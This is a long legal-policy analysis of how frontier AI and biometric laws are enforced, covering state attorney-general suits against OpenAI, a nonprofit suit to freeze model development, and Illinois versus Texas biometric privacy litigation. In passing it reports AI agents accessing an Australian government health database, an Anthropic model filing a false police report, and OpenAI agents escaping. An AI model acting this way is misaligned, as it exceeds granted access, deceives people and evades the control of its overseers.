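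The attorneys general chose to bring eight separate cases instead of a joint one. Brenna Bird of Iowa said this let each of them use their own state's consumer law, and Mike Hilgers of Nebraska wanted Nebraska parents on the jury, according to HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026). The burden falls mostly on OpenAI because no judge can consolidate cases pending in the courts of different states. The company must defend each case separately, and it could win in Iowa and lose in Kansas on nearly identical facts.

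Before the states sued, families had filed dozens of suits over ChatGPT, which gave the states specific allegations to build on. Iowa's petition cites cases in which parents blame the chatbot for a child's death. When only an attorney general can enforce a disclosure law, the state has no earlier private suits under that law to build on.

The Post Newspaper's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026) reports that Texas's attorney general sued both in October under the state's deceptive-practices law. Oregon sued on November 17, the day after California, seeking at least $2.035 billion. KLCC's *Oregon AG sues OpenAI, claims company knowingly endangers teens* (2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, acknowledged that no specific incident in the state had prompted the suit. He acted on incidents elsewhere and on his concern that technology was outpacing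 consumer protection. A private plaintiff who had suffered no injury would face dismissal for lack of standing, but an attorney general can sue to prevent harm that hasn't yet reached the state. None of the twelve cases, counting California's, had gone to trial by late November.

### Did politics choose the defendant?

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states, and many who hold the office later run for governor or senator. A suit against a famous company brings them more attention than a dispute over a missing document. They also face competing pressures from donors. The Republican and Democratic attorneys general's associations both raise money from companies that their members might investigate, and Eric Lipton of the New York Times documented in 2014 how corporate lobbyists courted attorneys general of both parties. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by AI investors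 and launched in 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments, opposes candidates who favour strict state AI rules.

The calendar gives some support to the charge that the suits are political.

| Suit against OpenAI | Party of the attorney general | Was the office on the ballot on November 3, 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Florida, June 1 | Republican | Yes |
| Eight states, October 14 | Seven Republicans, one Democrat | Six of the eight (not Montana or West Virginia) |
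| Texas, October | Republican | Yes, but Paxton sought a US Senate seat instead |
| California, November 16 | Democrat | Yes |
| Oregon, November 17 | Democrat | No |

Ten of the twelve states sued before the election, eight of them on a single day less than three weeks before it. Uthmeier, whom Governor Ron DeSantis had appointed, faced voters for the first time that November and filed his motion to stop new models five weeks before the election. But about 30 states were choosing an attorney general, so any eight that sued would probably have included five or six with the office on the ballot. The timing of the October suits is therefore more suspicious than which states filed them. Bonta and Rayfield don't fit an electoral motive. Bonta had been investigating OpenAI since at least September but sued 13 days after the election, too late for the suit to win him votes, and Rayfield's office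 wasn't on the ballot.

The wording of the suits also suggests coordination. In June, Florida's attorney general described ChatGPT as "a tool that feigns human compassion" to gather children's data. Iowa's attorney general used the same phrase in October, and Paxton's announcement changed only "feigns" to "fakes". Lawyers often borrow from one another's complaints, which makes suing cheaper for a small office. Because of this copying, the number of suits overstates how many attorneys general independently concluded that OpenAI broke the law.

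Party affiliation explains less than it first appears to. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), relaying the newsletter Platformer, describes the October group as having a "notable partisan cast", in contrast to the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023. But concern about chatbots crossed party lines before the lawsuits did. ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses* reports that 42 attorneys general wrote to companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025 to demand stronger safeguards. Lyn's *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (2026) reports that a coalition of 42 subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026 about its advertising, its data handling and its models' tendency to flatter users. The Republicans who sued in October also defied a Republican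 president who wanted states to leave AI alone.

Paul Nolette's *Federalism on Trial* (2015) traces how attorneys general used coordinated lawsuits and settlements to impose national rules on industries that legislatures had left alone. His 2017 article, *The Dual Role of State Attorneys General in American Federalism*, found that they tend to divide by party when they fight the federal government but often cooperate across parties when they pursue companies. By his account, the bipartisan subpoena is typical and the lopsided October group is an exception.

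In *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* (2018), Margaret Lemos and Ernest Young found that attorneys general are fairly polarized. They distinguish suits in which a state protects its freedom to set its own policy from suits in which groups of states compete to control national policy, and they expect the second kind to deepen polarization. Requiring OpenAI to tell Kansans the truth about ChatGPT leaves Oregon free to choose a different policy, but an order against developing self-improving models would affect every state, including those whose voters want the technology sooner.

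Politics probably affected when these states sued and what they asked for more than whether they had a case. Market share can explain why they chose OpenAI, since ChatGPT holds nearly half the American chatbot market. But market share wouldn't justify the same choice under a disclosure law, because a less well-known developer might follow its safety framework less carefully. Suing a company that voters haven't heard of would do little to help an attorney general win an election.

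### Whether voters are a better check than judges

Defenders of public enforcement reply that voters can remove an attorney general who abuses the power, but not a class-action lawyer. An attorney general can also drop a technically valid claim if pursuing it would do more harm than good. The office has to weigh the interests of residents who like the product, whereas a private lawyer owes a duty only to the client or the class.

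Elections are a weak check in practice, though. Voters cast one vote on everything the attorney general has done, from opioids to prisons, and they rarely learn which cases the office declined. An official who sues without good grounds may still gain from the headlines, because the case will often end after the election. In a private class action, a judge must approve any settlement and the lawyers' fees, and a lawyer paid a share of the winnings loses money on a bad case. Residents represented by an attorney general lack the protections that Lemos described for class members.

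Elections discourage attorneys general from bringing unpopular suits more than they encourage them to bring obscure ones. Voters don't see the typical breach of SB 53, and no attorney general gains much by proving that a developer omitted a risk summary. Under a disclosure law, politics is therefore more likely to produce too few cases than too many. Private plaintiffs could fill the gap, but only if the law made such cases worth bringing.

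### Outside lawyers paid from the winnings

Attorneys general often hire private firms to work on their cases, which makes public and private enforcement harder to separate. Reuters' *State attorney general actions* (2023), a commentary for lawyers who defend such cases, lists the usual reasons. The office may lack staff or money, it may already have a relationship with the firm, or the firm may have proposed a new legal theory that suits the office's political goals. The firm usually works for a contingency fee, a percentage of what the state recovers, so the state risks little if it loses.

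PYMNTS's *Eight States Bring Parallel Lawsuits Against OpenAI Over Safety Issues* reports that at least six states had hired outside firms to sue technology companies before the October suits. Texas used such firms in the biometric-privacy case that Meta settled for $1.4 billion. Reuters' commentary reports that eight Republican attorneys general gave the growth of this type of litigation as one reason for leaving their national association in 2022, complaining that it resembled the work of plaintiffs' lawyers more than an effort to compensate victims.

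The main legal protection is control by public lawyers. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), part of the lead-paint litigation, California's Supreme Court let local governments hire contingency-fee lawyers for a public-nuisance case as long as government lawyers kept control of important decisions, including whether to settle. The rule addresses the objection that someone with a financial stake is exercising the state's power, but it doesn't remove the stake. A firm paid a share of the recovery has little reason to fight for safeguards that bring in no money.

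Contingency fees also work poorly for the disclosure cases in which states most need outside help. A 10 percent share of Oregon's $2.035 billion demand would be $203.5 million, enough to justify years of work and a large risk of losing. A firm that won SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation would earn $250,000 even at 25 percent, probably less than the cost of proving that a developer skipped a technical test. Unless the state could combine many violations or add a UCL claim with a larger potential award, it would have to pay outside lawyers by the hour or use its own.

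### Pressure from Washington

President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 that aims to replace state AI rules with a single federal standard. The order can't by itself stop states from regulating AI, though ABC Color's *Jueza nombrada por Trump revisará demanda de Florida contra ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as requiring them not to. Preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorized. The president can direct his own departments, and the order told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband funding from states that have them.

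Congress has so far refused to pass a general law preempting state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and an attempt to add preemption to that year's defence bill also failed. In March 2026, the White House proposed that Congress stop states from regulating AI development but leave their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety in place. Kris Kobach of Kansas complained in October that most of the more than 150 AI bills in Congress hadn't received even a committee vote. No general preemption statute was in force when voters elected a new Congress on November 3. Bills that the outgoing Congress hasn't passed by early January 2027 will lapse, and a new one will usually need 60 votes in the Senate, which means support from both parties.

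The White House's proposal would favor general laws over specific ones, reversing their usual relationship. It would probably end SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois act, which regulate developers directly, and spare most of the claims about ChatGPT and teenagers. States could still punish a misleading advertisement after somebody relied on it, but they could no longer require a safety framework in advance. Florida's request to stop new models would be harder to classify, because Uthmeier is using a general consumer law to regulate development.

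### Challenging a law before anyone enforces it

A company can challenge a state law before being penalized under it. Under *Ex parte Young* (1908), it can ask a federal court to stop a state official from enforcing an unconstitutional statute if the official has some connection with enforcing it and the company faces a credible threat of enforcement. This is simpler when the law names one public enforcer, because the company knows whom to sue and a single order can remove most of the risk.

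X Corp., Elon Musk's social-media company, successfully challenged a California law requiring platforms to report how they moderate hate speech and disinformation. In 2024, a federal appeals court held that the reporting requirements probably violated the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. The state settled in 2025, agreeing not to enforce the requirements and paying about $345,000 toward X's legal fees. AI developers could make a similar argument against SB 53, although a summary of safety tests is closer to ordinary commercial information than an account of what a company considers hateful is.

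Musk's AI company, xAI, has had less success with its suit against Bonta over AB 2013, the law on training-data summaries. The company argued that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without compensation and was too vague. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied a preliminary injunction. He found that xAI hadn't identified its supposed secrets specifically enough and hadn't shown that it was likely to win its speech claim. Because the ruling was preliminary, xAI can still present better evidence.

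AB 2013 has no enforcement clause, so both public lawyers and private plaintiffs would have to enforce it through the UCL. Even if xAI had won, an order against Bonta wouldn't have bound private plaintiffs.

When only the attorney general can enforce a law, a promise not to enforce it can effectively suspend the law, as happened in Colorado. In April 2026, xAI sued over the state's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which only the attorney general could enforce, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The attorney general agreed not to enforce the law while legislators reconsidered it, and in May they replaced it with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. No court had ruled on xAI's constitutional claims by then. The attorney general's promise could not have suspended the law if private people had also been able to sue.

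Texas designed its 2021 abortion law, SB 8, to prevent clinics from challenging it in court before it was enforced. The law banned most abortions after about six weeks, forbade state officials to enforce the ban, and let almost anyone sue a provider for at least $10,000. In *Whole Woman's Health v. Jackson* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that clinics couldn't bring such a challenge against the attorney general, who had no power to enforce the ban, or against the state's judges and court clerks. It let them sue only licensing officials. In 2022 the Texas Supreme Court ruled that those officials couldn't enforce the law either, which ended that challenge too. Clinics could still argue in their defence that the law was unconstitutional once someone sued them, but the threat of many suits had already stopped most of the abortions it banned.

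A disclosure law could let both the attorney general and private people sue. Under such a law, developers could still sue the attorney general before enforcement began, but winning would block only the attorney general's enforcement, not private suits. Developers would lose an early, cheap way to test the law, and the state would lose a way to settle doubts about it before companies spent money on compliance.

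Current laws leave developers in a strong position. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a federal injunction generally protects only the parties that asked for it, but SB 53's penalties apply to so few companies that all of them could join one suit. An injunction would stop Bonta from collecting the $1 million penalty, but it wouldn't stop a private plaintiff from citing a breach of SB 53 in a UCL case, if California's courts allow that kind of claim.

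## The nonprofits' lawsuit against five AI developers

On November 12, 2026, four days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit from building more capable models. No statute gives a nonprofit the right to sue over frontier AI risk, so the plaintiffs relied on the Unfair Competition Law (UCL). A private group would also have to use the UCL to enforce SB 53.

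### What the nonprofits allege

The plaintiffs are the consumer group Public Citizen; Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's safety online; The Alliance for Secure AI; and Irreplaceable Education Fund. Their lawyer Matthew Platkin is a former attorney general of New Jersey. In a press release that the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, he accuses the companies of causing a public nuisance by knowingly developing AI systems that pose catastrophic risks.

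California also accuses OpenAI of this, but the nonprofits can't do so as directly. Section 3493 of the Civil Code lets private plaintiffs sue over a public nuisance only if it causes them a special injury, beyond what everyone else suffers. According to *Just the Docs* (Nagle, 2026), the nonprofits instead bring a single claim under the UCL, with the nuisance as the wrongful practice. The developers can object that plaintiffs without a special injury shouldn't avoid the requirement by suing under another statute.

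Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the complaint lists five practices as unlawful, including recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) and the development of artificial general intelligence. No California statute forbids either, so the nonprofits have to show that these practices break a more general law.

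Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* opens with the Hugging Face attack and several smaller incidents, including OpenAI's agents getting into an Australian government health database and an Anthropic model sending the Philadelphia police a false report. It then quotes the companies' own warnings. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the risk of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. In a November filing for investors, Anthropic wrote that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover an AI catastrophe.

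The nonprofits could collect this evidence from newspapers and public filings, but unlike Bonta, they had no power to demand internal records before suing. The warnings help prove that the companies knew about the risks, but they don't prove that any company broke a law. A judge may also hesitate to punish executives for candour that disclosure laws are meant to encourage.

The nonprofits also cite a law that bars AI developers from arguing in their defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, according to Athrappully (2026), in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*. Under that law, AB 316 of 2025, plaintiffs must still prove the rest of their case.

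### The order they want

Athrappully reports that the nonprofits want an immediate injunction barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its most capable current model. According to Nagle, they also want the court to prohibit AI systems from autonomously directing AI research. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* describes this as a ban on AI that continuously improves without human oversight.

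A judge would need a way to decide which of two models is more capable. A new model may write better code but give worse medical advice, and a company could improve an old model by connecting it to better tools. The order would also hold each company at its current level, which would protect the leader from competition by the other four. Developers outside the lawsuit, including those in China, could overtake all five.

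Phil Aroneanu, who runs the plaintiff Irreplaceable Education Fund, said that a pause must define the prohibited work, provide for verification and set consequences for violations, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks halt to new AI model development*, which relays an Al Jazeera report. He thinks this would take government inspections and the authority to stop work. A judge can appoint an outside monitor but has no staff of inspectors.

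The judge could also decline to decide the case. UCL remedies are discretionary, and in *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), a California appeals court held that judges may abstain when a UCL claim would require them to decide complex economic policy better left to legislators and regulators. A judge would have more reason to abstain if asked to set the pace of AI development than if asked to order the publication of a missing document.

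Another obstacle is the bond that California judges must require from a party that obtains a temporary injunction, to cover the defendant's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong. Public officials are exempt. Judges have discretion over the amount, but freezing five companies' main products could cost them billions of dollars, and the nonprofits might not be able to afford a bond for even a small fraction of that. They could avoid the bond by waiting for a permanent injunction after trial, but by then the developers might have released several more generations of models.

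The nonprofits face less risk over legal fees than the developers do. California's public-interest fee statute may require the developers to pay the nonprofits' lawyers if the nonprofits win, but it doesn't normally require the nonprofits to pay the developers' lawyers if they lose.

### How the suit uses SB 53

The complaint's caption cites only the UCL, and press accounts describe no claim that a developer broke one of SB 53's duties, such as the duty to publish a framework and follow it. Athrappully reports that the nonprofits allege the developers violated three California public policies: promoting the safe development of frontier AI, preventing businesses from creating public nuisances, and protecting computer systems from unauthorized access. SB 53 probably enters the case as the source of the first policy.

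The suit therefore borrows SB 53 only loosely. In courts that tie an "unfair" practice to a policy the legislature has declared, SB 53 could supply the policy. But SB 53 requires disclosure and does not require developers to stop work. The governor vetoed SB 1047, which could have kept a dangerous model off the market, and a judge would have trouble finding a ban on new models in SB 53, the milder law that replaced it.

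A narrower suit would accuse one developer of breaking one promise in its framework and ask the court to order the developer to keep it. That suit would raise a question the nonprofits have largely avoided, whether SB 53 lets private plaintiffs use a violation of its terms as the basis for a claim under a different law.

### Can a private plaintiff borrow SB 53?

A developer that breaks SB 53 has committed an unlawful business practice under the UCL, unless SB 53 or another law prevents the claim.

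In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), a supermarket chain argued, much as an AI developer would, that the legislature had meant to leave enforcement to public officials. California's health department enforced a law against tobacco sales to minors through civil penalties, and prosecutors enforced the criminal ban. The California Supreme Court rejected the argument because neither law withdrew the remedies that the UCL ordinarily provides.

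In *Cel-Tech v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999), the court then limited the exceptions to laws that bar the claim or permit the conduct. It distinguished permitting an activity from merely failing to forbid it, so a developer can't argue that SB 53 permits everything it leaves unregulated.

It is harder to say what counts as a bar, because judges created the best-known one without explicit statutory language. California's Unfair Insurance Practices Act prohibits insurers from handling claims unfairly and lets the state insurance commissioner enforce that rule. In *Moradi-Shalal v. Fireman's Fund* (1988), the California Supreme Court overruled its nine-year-old decision letting injured people sue insurers under the act. The court found little evidence that the legislature had wanted private suits, and it worried that people were settling their claims and then suing again over how the insurer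 had negotiated. Appeals courts later refused to let plaintiffs bring the same claims under the UCL.

The court returned to the insurance act in *Zhang v. Superior Court* (2013), in which a policyholder sued over an insurer's response to a fire. It held that a UCL claim can't rest on a breach of the insurance act alone. But the policyholder could sue under the UCL because the insurer's alleged conduct also amounted to false advertising and bad faith under judge-made law.

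On the same day, the court decided *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), the closest precedent for SB 53. Customers accused the bank of failing to give them the fee notices required by the federal Truth in Savings Act. Congress had repealed customers' right to sue under that act, leaving enforcement to federal regulators. The court still allowed the UCL suit because Congress had kept a provision preserving consistent state laws on the same subject, which the court read as leaving states free to provide their own remedy.

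The legislature expressly forbade borrowing in the California Consumer Privacy Act. The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022, which regulates online services that children use, is a better comparison for SB 53. Like SB 53, it lets only the attorney general recover its civil penalties, but it also has a separate sentence ruling out private suits under that law "or any other law". The legislature would not have needed that sentence if the attorney-general clause were enough to stop borrowing.

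That comparison is the best argument for private plaintiffs, and *Rose* strengthens it. Like the Truth in Savings Act, SB 53 requires disclosure, relies on a public enforcer, and preserves rights and remedies under existing law. Congress went further than California's legislature by removing an existing private right to sue, and the court still allowed the suit.

The developers' best argument starts with *Moradi-Shalal*, which shows that a statute can bar private suits without an explicit ban. They can add *Loeffler v. Target* (2014), in which the California Supreme Court stopped customers from using the UCL to recover sales tax that the store had allegedly overcharged on coffee. The state's tax code already had a full system for deciding such disputes, and private suits would have interfered with it. The developers would make the same argument about SB 53's capped penalty and single enforcer,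 and add that a private suit over an unreported incident might force confidential material into court. They can also distinguish *Rose*, because that court was interpreting Congress's decision to leave room for state law.

The plaintiffs have the stronger argument. The tax code gave Target's customers an alternative, because the state could decide whether the tax was due and order refunds, but SB 53 has no procedure for deciding an outsider's complaint. The insurance commissioner had broad powers to investigate insurers and order them to stop, whereas SB 53 gives California's attorney general little more than a penalty. Confidentiality is a good reason to seal documents in a particular case but a weaker reason to bar suits over a framework that anyone can read online. No appeals court has decided the point, though, and a judge who disliked the nonprofits' request for a freeze might be tempted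 to rule against them on it.

The answer would matter more for some breaches than for others, because of the rule in *Zhang*.

| Breach of SB 53 | If courts allow borrowing | If courts treat SB 53 like the insurance act |
|---|---|---|
| Missing or incomplete framework | Possible UCL claim | No claim |
| Unreported incident | Possible UCL claim, if the plaintiff learns of it | No claim |
| Broken promise in a framework | Possible UCL claim | Claim only if the promise also deceived customers |
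| False statement about safety | Possible UCL claim | Possible UCL claim for deception |

### Staff time as lost money

Private plaintiffs can borrow a legal duty from another law, but Proposition 64 also requires them to have lost money or property. The nonprofits claim that they had to divert resources from planned work to respond to the dangers of each company's models, according to the Associated Press account in Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*.

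The nonprofits rely mainly on *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023). Aetna had allegedly punished doctors for referring patients outside its network. The association spent staff time investigating the policy and advising its members, and sued. The California Supreme Court held that an organization meets the lost-money requirement when it spends resources responding to a practice that threatens its mission. The mission must be genuine and predate the dispute, and the spending must be separate from preparing a lawsuit. Staff time counts even if the organization would have paid the same salaries anyway.

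Some of the AI nonprofits fit this rule better than others. Heat Initiative could show that it had planned work on children's safety and moved staff to another subject. An organization formed to warn people about advanced AI may have diverted nothing, since responding to AI dangers was already its job. It can reply that the doctors' association was also doing its ordinary job when it advised doctors. All four must connect their spending to particular practices and defendants. According to UA.News, they describe responding to almost daily crises across the industry, so Google can fairly ask which of that work it caused.

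The *Aetna* rule would better suit a narrower case. The Midas Project's mission is to monitor AI companies. If its staff spent paid hours examining OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex and warning the public, Midas could claim that the alleged breach cost it money. The UCL allows four years to sue even when the borrowed law has a shorter deadline, so Midas could sue until February 2030, about three years after the state's probable deadline for seeking an SB 53 penalty.

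In such a case, Midas could win an order against future breaches but no damages or penalty. The court could issue that order only if there were a threat that the conduct would continue or recur. A developer that published a missing framework after receiving the complaint could argue that the judge had nothing left to order.

### What a customer can recover

Customers pay AI developers, so they may find it easier to prove a loss. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let people sue over locks labelled "Made in U.S.A." that contained foreign parts. The locks worked, but the buyers had lost money because they wouldn't have bought them without the label. If a claim depends on a misrepresentation, though, the plaintiff must have relied on it. In a class action, usually only the named plaintiffs have to prove this.

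A ChatGPT subscriber who chose the service because OpenAI advertised its safety testing could meet that standard. But few subscribers read a frontier AI framework before paying, and someone who never looked for one can hardly have relied on it. A consumer suit over a missing framework would be harder still, because the subscriber would have to prove that she would have seen the document if the company had published it and would then have acted differently.

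A proposed class action against Anthropic is the kind of claim that fits *Kwikset* easily. Subscribers sued in June 2026 over plans advertised as offering five or twenty times the usage of a cheaper one, and say they received far less, according to Law360's *Anthropic Lied About Pricier Plans, Claude Max Users Say*. A federal magistrate judge has since narrowed the case but let it proceed, finding the advertising plausibly misleading, as Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports. The subscribers can compare what they paid with what they got, whereas a company's promise to test a model for biological-weapons risk mostly affects people who aren't its customers.

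Even a successful customer would recover little under the UCL. In *Korea Supply v. Lockheed Martin* (2003), a company had lost a commission of more than $30 million when a rival allegedly won a military contract through bribes and sexual favours. The California Supreme Court refused to award the company the rival's profits because private UCL plaintiffs can recover only money or property in which they had an ownership interest, and the company had never owned those profits. For the same reason, a nonprofit can win an injunction but not restitution, since the money it spent on staff never went to the developer.

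Restitution deters much less than statutory damages. Suppose the developer that could save $2 million by skipping a promised assessment had 200,000 subscribers, each paying $240 a year. If a judge valued the false safety claim at 5 percent of the price, restitution would be $2.4 million. With a 40 percent chance of suit, a 25 percent chance of losing and a $3 million defence, the expected cost of skipping the assessment would be $1.44 million, less than the $2 million saved. Statutory damages of $1,000 per subscriber raised the expected cost to $21.2 million.

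Most of the $1.44 million is defence costs, which the company would also pay if someone sued it by mistake. A compliant developer with a 20 percent chance of suit and a 10 percent chance of losing has an expected cost of about $650,000. The threat of suit therefore adds only about $790,000 to the incentive to comply.

### Arbitration and federal court

Many customers can't bring a class action because the company's terms of service send disputes to a private arbitrator and forbid class claims. The US Supreme Court upheld such terms in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011). Few people would arbitrate alone over part of a $240 subscription. OpenAI's consumer terms have long required arbitration unless the user opts out, while Google's general terms send disputes to court.

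California limits this defence in one respect. In *McGill v. Citibank* (2017), its Supreme Court held that a company can't make customers give up the right to seek a public injunction, an order that mainly protects the general public from future violations. A subscriber who agreed to arbitrate could still ask an arbitrator or a judge for an order requiring truthful safety statements. Nonprofits that sue over their own diverted resources, rather than as customers, can make the simpler argument that the terms of service don't apply to their claim.

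Defendants can move most class actions to federal court if the claims exceed $5 million and at least one class member is from a different state than a defendant. Federal judges then apply *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), which requires a concrete injury. A subscriber who overpaid because of a false advertisement has one, but a reader who only found a risk summary missing probably doesn't. Federal judges in California also refuse restitution under the state's Unfair Competition Law when damages would be an adequate remedy.

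Federal standing law is even less favourable to the nonprofits. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that groups opposed to an abortion drug could sue because they had spent money studying and opposing it. California's *Aetna* decision may allow standing on that basis in state court, which helps explain why the nonprofits filed in San Francisco Superior Court and pleaded only a state claim. If the developers moved the case to federal court, a judge who found no standing would normally have to send it back.

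### Subscribers who oppose a slowdown

Not all private suits push developers toward caution. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI unit over an alleged agreement to slow AI development, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei had published an essay on September 12 calling for industrywide cooperation on the pace of development, and leaders of the other three companies endorsed it that day. The plaintiffs argue that this was an illegal agreement between competitors that makes their subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

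Antitrust law gives subscribers stronger incentives to sue than the UCL gives safety groups. Successful plaintiffs recover their legal fees and three times their damages. If, hypothetically, a slowdown reduced the value of a $240 subscription by 10 percent, each subscriber could claim $72 after tripling, and 10 million subscribers could claim $720 million. A lawyer paid only on success might prefer such a case to one about a missing risk summary.

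The subscribers can also cite *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), in which engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The US Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition itself was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Safety motives alone therefore won't justify an agreement among AI developers to delay their products.

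The subscribers' harder task is to prove that an agreement exists. Several chief executives praising the same essay is weaker evidence than a secret deal to cancel products, and companies may slow down for their own reasons, as OpenAI did when it paused training after its agents escaped. The subscribers must also show that a coordinated slowdown reduced the value of what they bought, which is difficult when models keep improving. A federal judge refused SpaceX's request to separate itself from the other defendants (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

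Amodei anticipated the legal problem. According to CBS News, he proposed that the federal government issue a narrow antitrust waiver for some safety conversations. Neither the nonprofits nor California's attorney general can grant such a waiver.

The antitrust suit could make the nonprofits' case harder to settle. Four of the companies are defendants in both suits, and if they jointly promised the nonprofits to stop building stronger models, the subscribers could cite that promise as the agreement they need to prove. An order that a judge imposed on each company after a contested trial would carry less antitrust risk but would take much longer to obtain.

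## Biometric privacy in Illinois and Texas

Illinois and Texas come closer than any other pair of states to a controlled comparison of private and public enforcement. Both require companies to inform people and get their consent before collecting fingerprints, voiceprints or scans of faces, hands and eyes. The Illinois statute took effect in October 2008 and the Texas statute in April 2009. Illinois lets the people affected sue, while Texas relies on its attorney general to enforce its law, as the frontier AI laws rely on attorneys general. Private lawyers have sued hundreds of companies a year in Illinois. Texas filed its first known case in 2022 and settled it for $1.4 billion.

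### Three biometric laws

Illinois legislators reasoned that a person can replace a stolen password but not a fingerprint. Their Biometric Information Privacy Act requires a company to tell people in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long, to get a written release, and to publish a policy on when it will destroy the data. Texas also requires notice and consent, though not necessarily in writing, and doesn't require a published policy. A company there must destroy the data within a year after its reason for collecting them ends.

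Washington passed a weaker law in 2017. A company can comply by giving notice, getting consent or offering a way to stop later commercial use, according to the Washington State Legislature's *Enrollment, disclosure, and retention of biometric identifiers*. The law exempts collection for security purposes.

| | Illinois | Texas | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | October 2008 | April 2009 | 2017 |
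| Before collecting data | Written notice and a written release | Notice and consent | Notice, consent or a way to opt out |
| Who can enforce | Any person "aggrieved" by a violation | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Sum per violation | $1,000 if negligent, $5,000 if intentional or reckless, or actual damages if greater | Civil penalty of up to $25,000 | Penalties under the consumer-protection act |

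Section 20 of the Illinois act also lets a winning plaintiff recover legal fees, including expert witness fees (Illinois General Assembly, *740 ILCS 14/20*). The Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code* provides that the attorney general "may bring an action" for the penalty, nearly the wording New York used in the RAISE Act. The Texas attorney general's office reads this as exclusive authority. A 2023 Texas bill would have let affected individuals sue for the same $25,000, but the current text contains no such right. Washington's legislature was more explicit, making its law enforceable "solely by the attorney general" (Washington State Legislature, *Application of consumer protection act*).

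### Seven quiet years, then hundreds of suits

Plaintiffs rarely used the right to sue at first, filing about two cases a year in Illinois from 2008 to 2016. OnLabor, a blog on labour law, traces the later rise in lawsuits to 2015, when five class actions accused Facebook and the photo company Shutterfly of scanning faces in users' pictures without consent. Lawyers then noticed that thousands of employers were similarly using time clocks that scanned workers' fingerprints without consent.

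The Illinois Supreme Court removed the main obstacle to private suits in *Rosenbach v. Six Flags* (2019). A theme park had taken a 14-year-old's thumbprint for a season pass without the written notice and release the act requires, and his mother sued. Neither could point to any harm. The act lets any "aggrieved" person sue, and the court held that a violation of a person's rights under the act was enough to meet that standard. After the ruling, workers who had clocked in by fingerprint without signing a release could sue without showing any further harm.

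Most of the yearly counts below come from Duane Morris, a law firm that defends companies in these cases. *DMCAR Trend #4* (Maatman and Riley, 2026) and Legal Newsline published them. The 2019 figure comes from *A Bad Match* (2021), a paper by the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform.

| Year | Suits filed under the Illinois act | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2016 | About 2 a year | Facebook and Shutterfly suits in 2015 |
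| 2017 | Fewer than 60 | |
| 2019 | Close to 300 | *Rosenbach*, January |
| 2022 | 362 | First jury verdict, October |
| 2023 | 417 | *Tims* and *Cothron*, February |
| 2024 | 427 | Legislature limits damages, August |
| 2025 | 150 | |

Other counts are lower, probably because each search covered a different share of state-court files. *Who Benefits from BIPA?* (Harger, 2023), a study for the industry group Chamber of Progress, found 9 suits in 2018 and 134 in 2019. Both counts rose steeply in 2019, the year of *Rosenbach*.

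### When every scan counted

Two rulings in February 2023 greatly raised the damages companies could owe. In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, the Illinois Supreme Court gave plaintiffs five years to sue. In *Cothron v. White Castle*, it held that a new claim arises each time a company scans the same person.

If an employer's 500 workers each scan a finger four times a day, 250 days a year, they make 2.5 million scans in five years. At $1,000 per scan, the employer would owe $2.5 billion for failing to collect 500 signatures. White Castle, a hamburger chain, estimated its own exposure at more than $17 billion. The court doubted that the legislature had meant to destroy businesses, noted that judges appeared to have discretion to award less, and invited lawmakers to revisit the act.

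Companies have paid far less than the damages they could have faced. White Castle settled for about $9.4 million, a little under $1,000 per worker. In *Rogers v. BNSF Railway*, the first of these cases to reach a jury, 45,600 truck drivers won $5,000 each, or $228 million. The judge later set the damages aside because they were discretionary, and the railway settled for $75 million. But a defendant that might lose billions has a strong reason to settle even a claim it would probably win.

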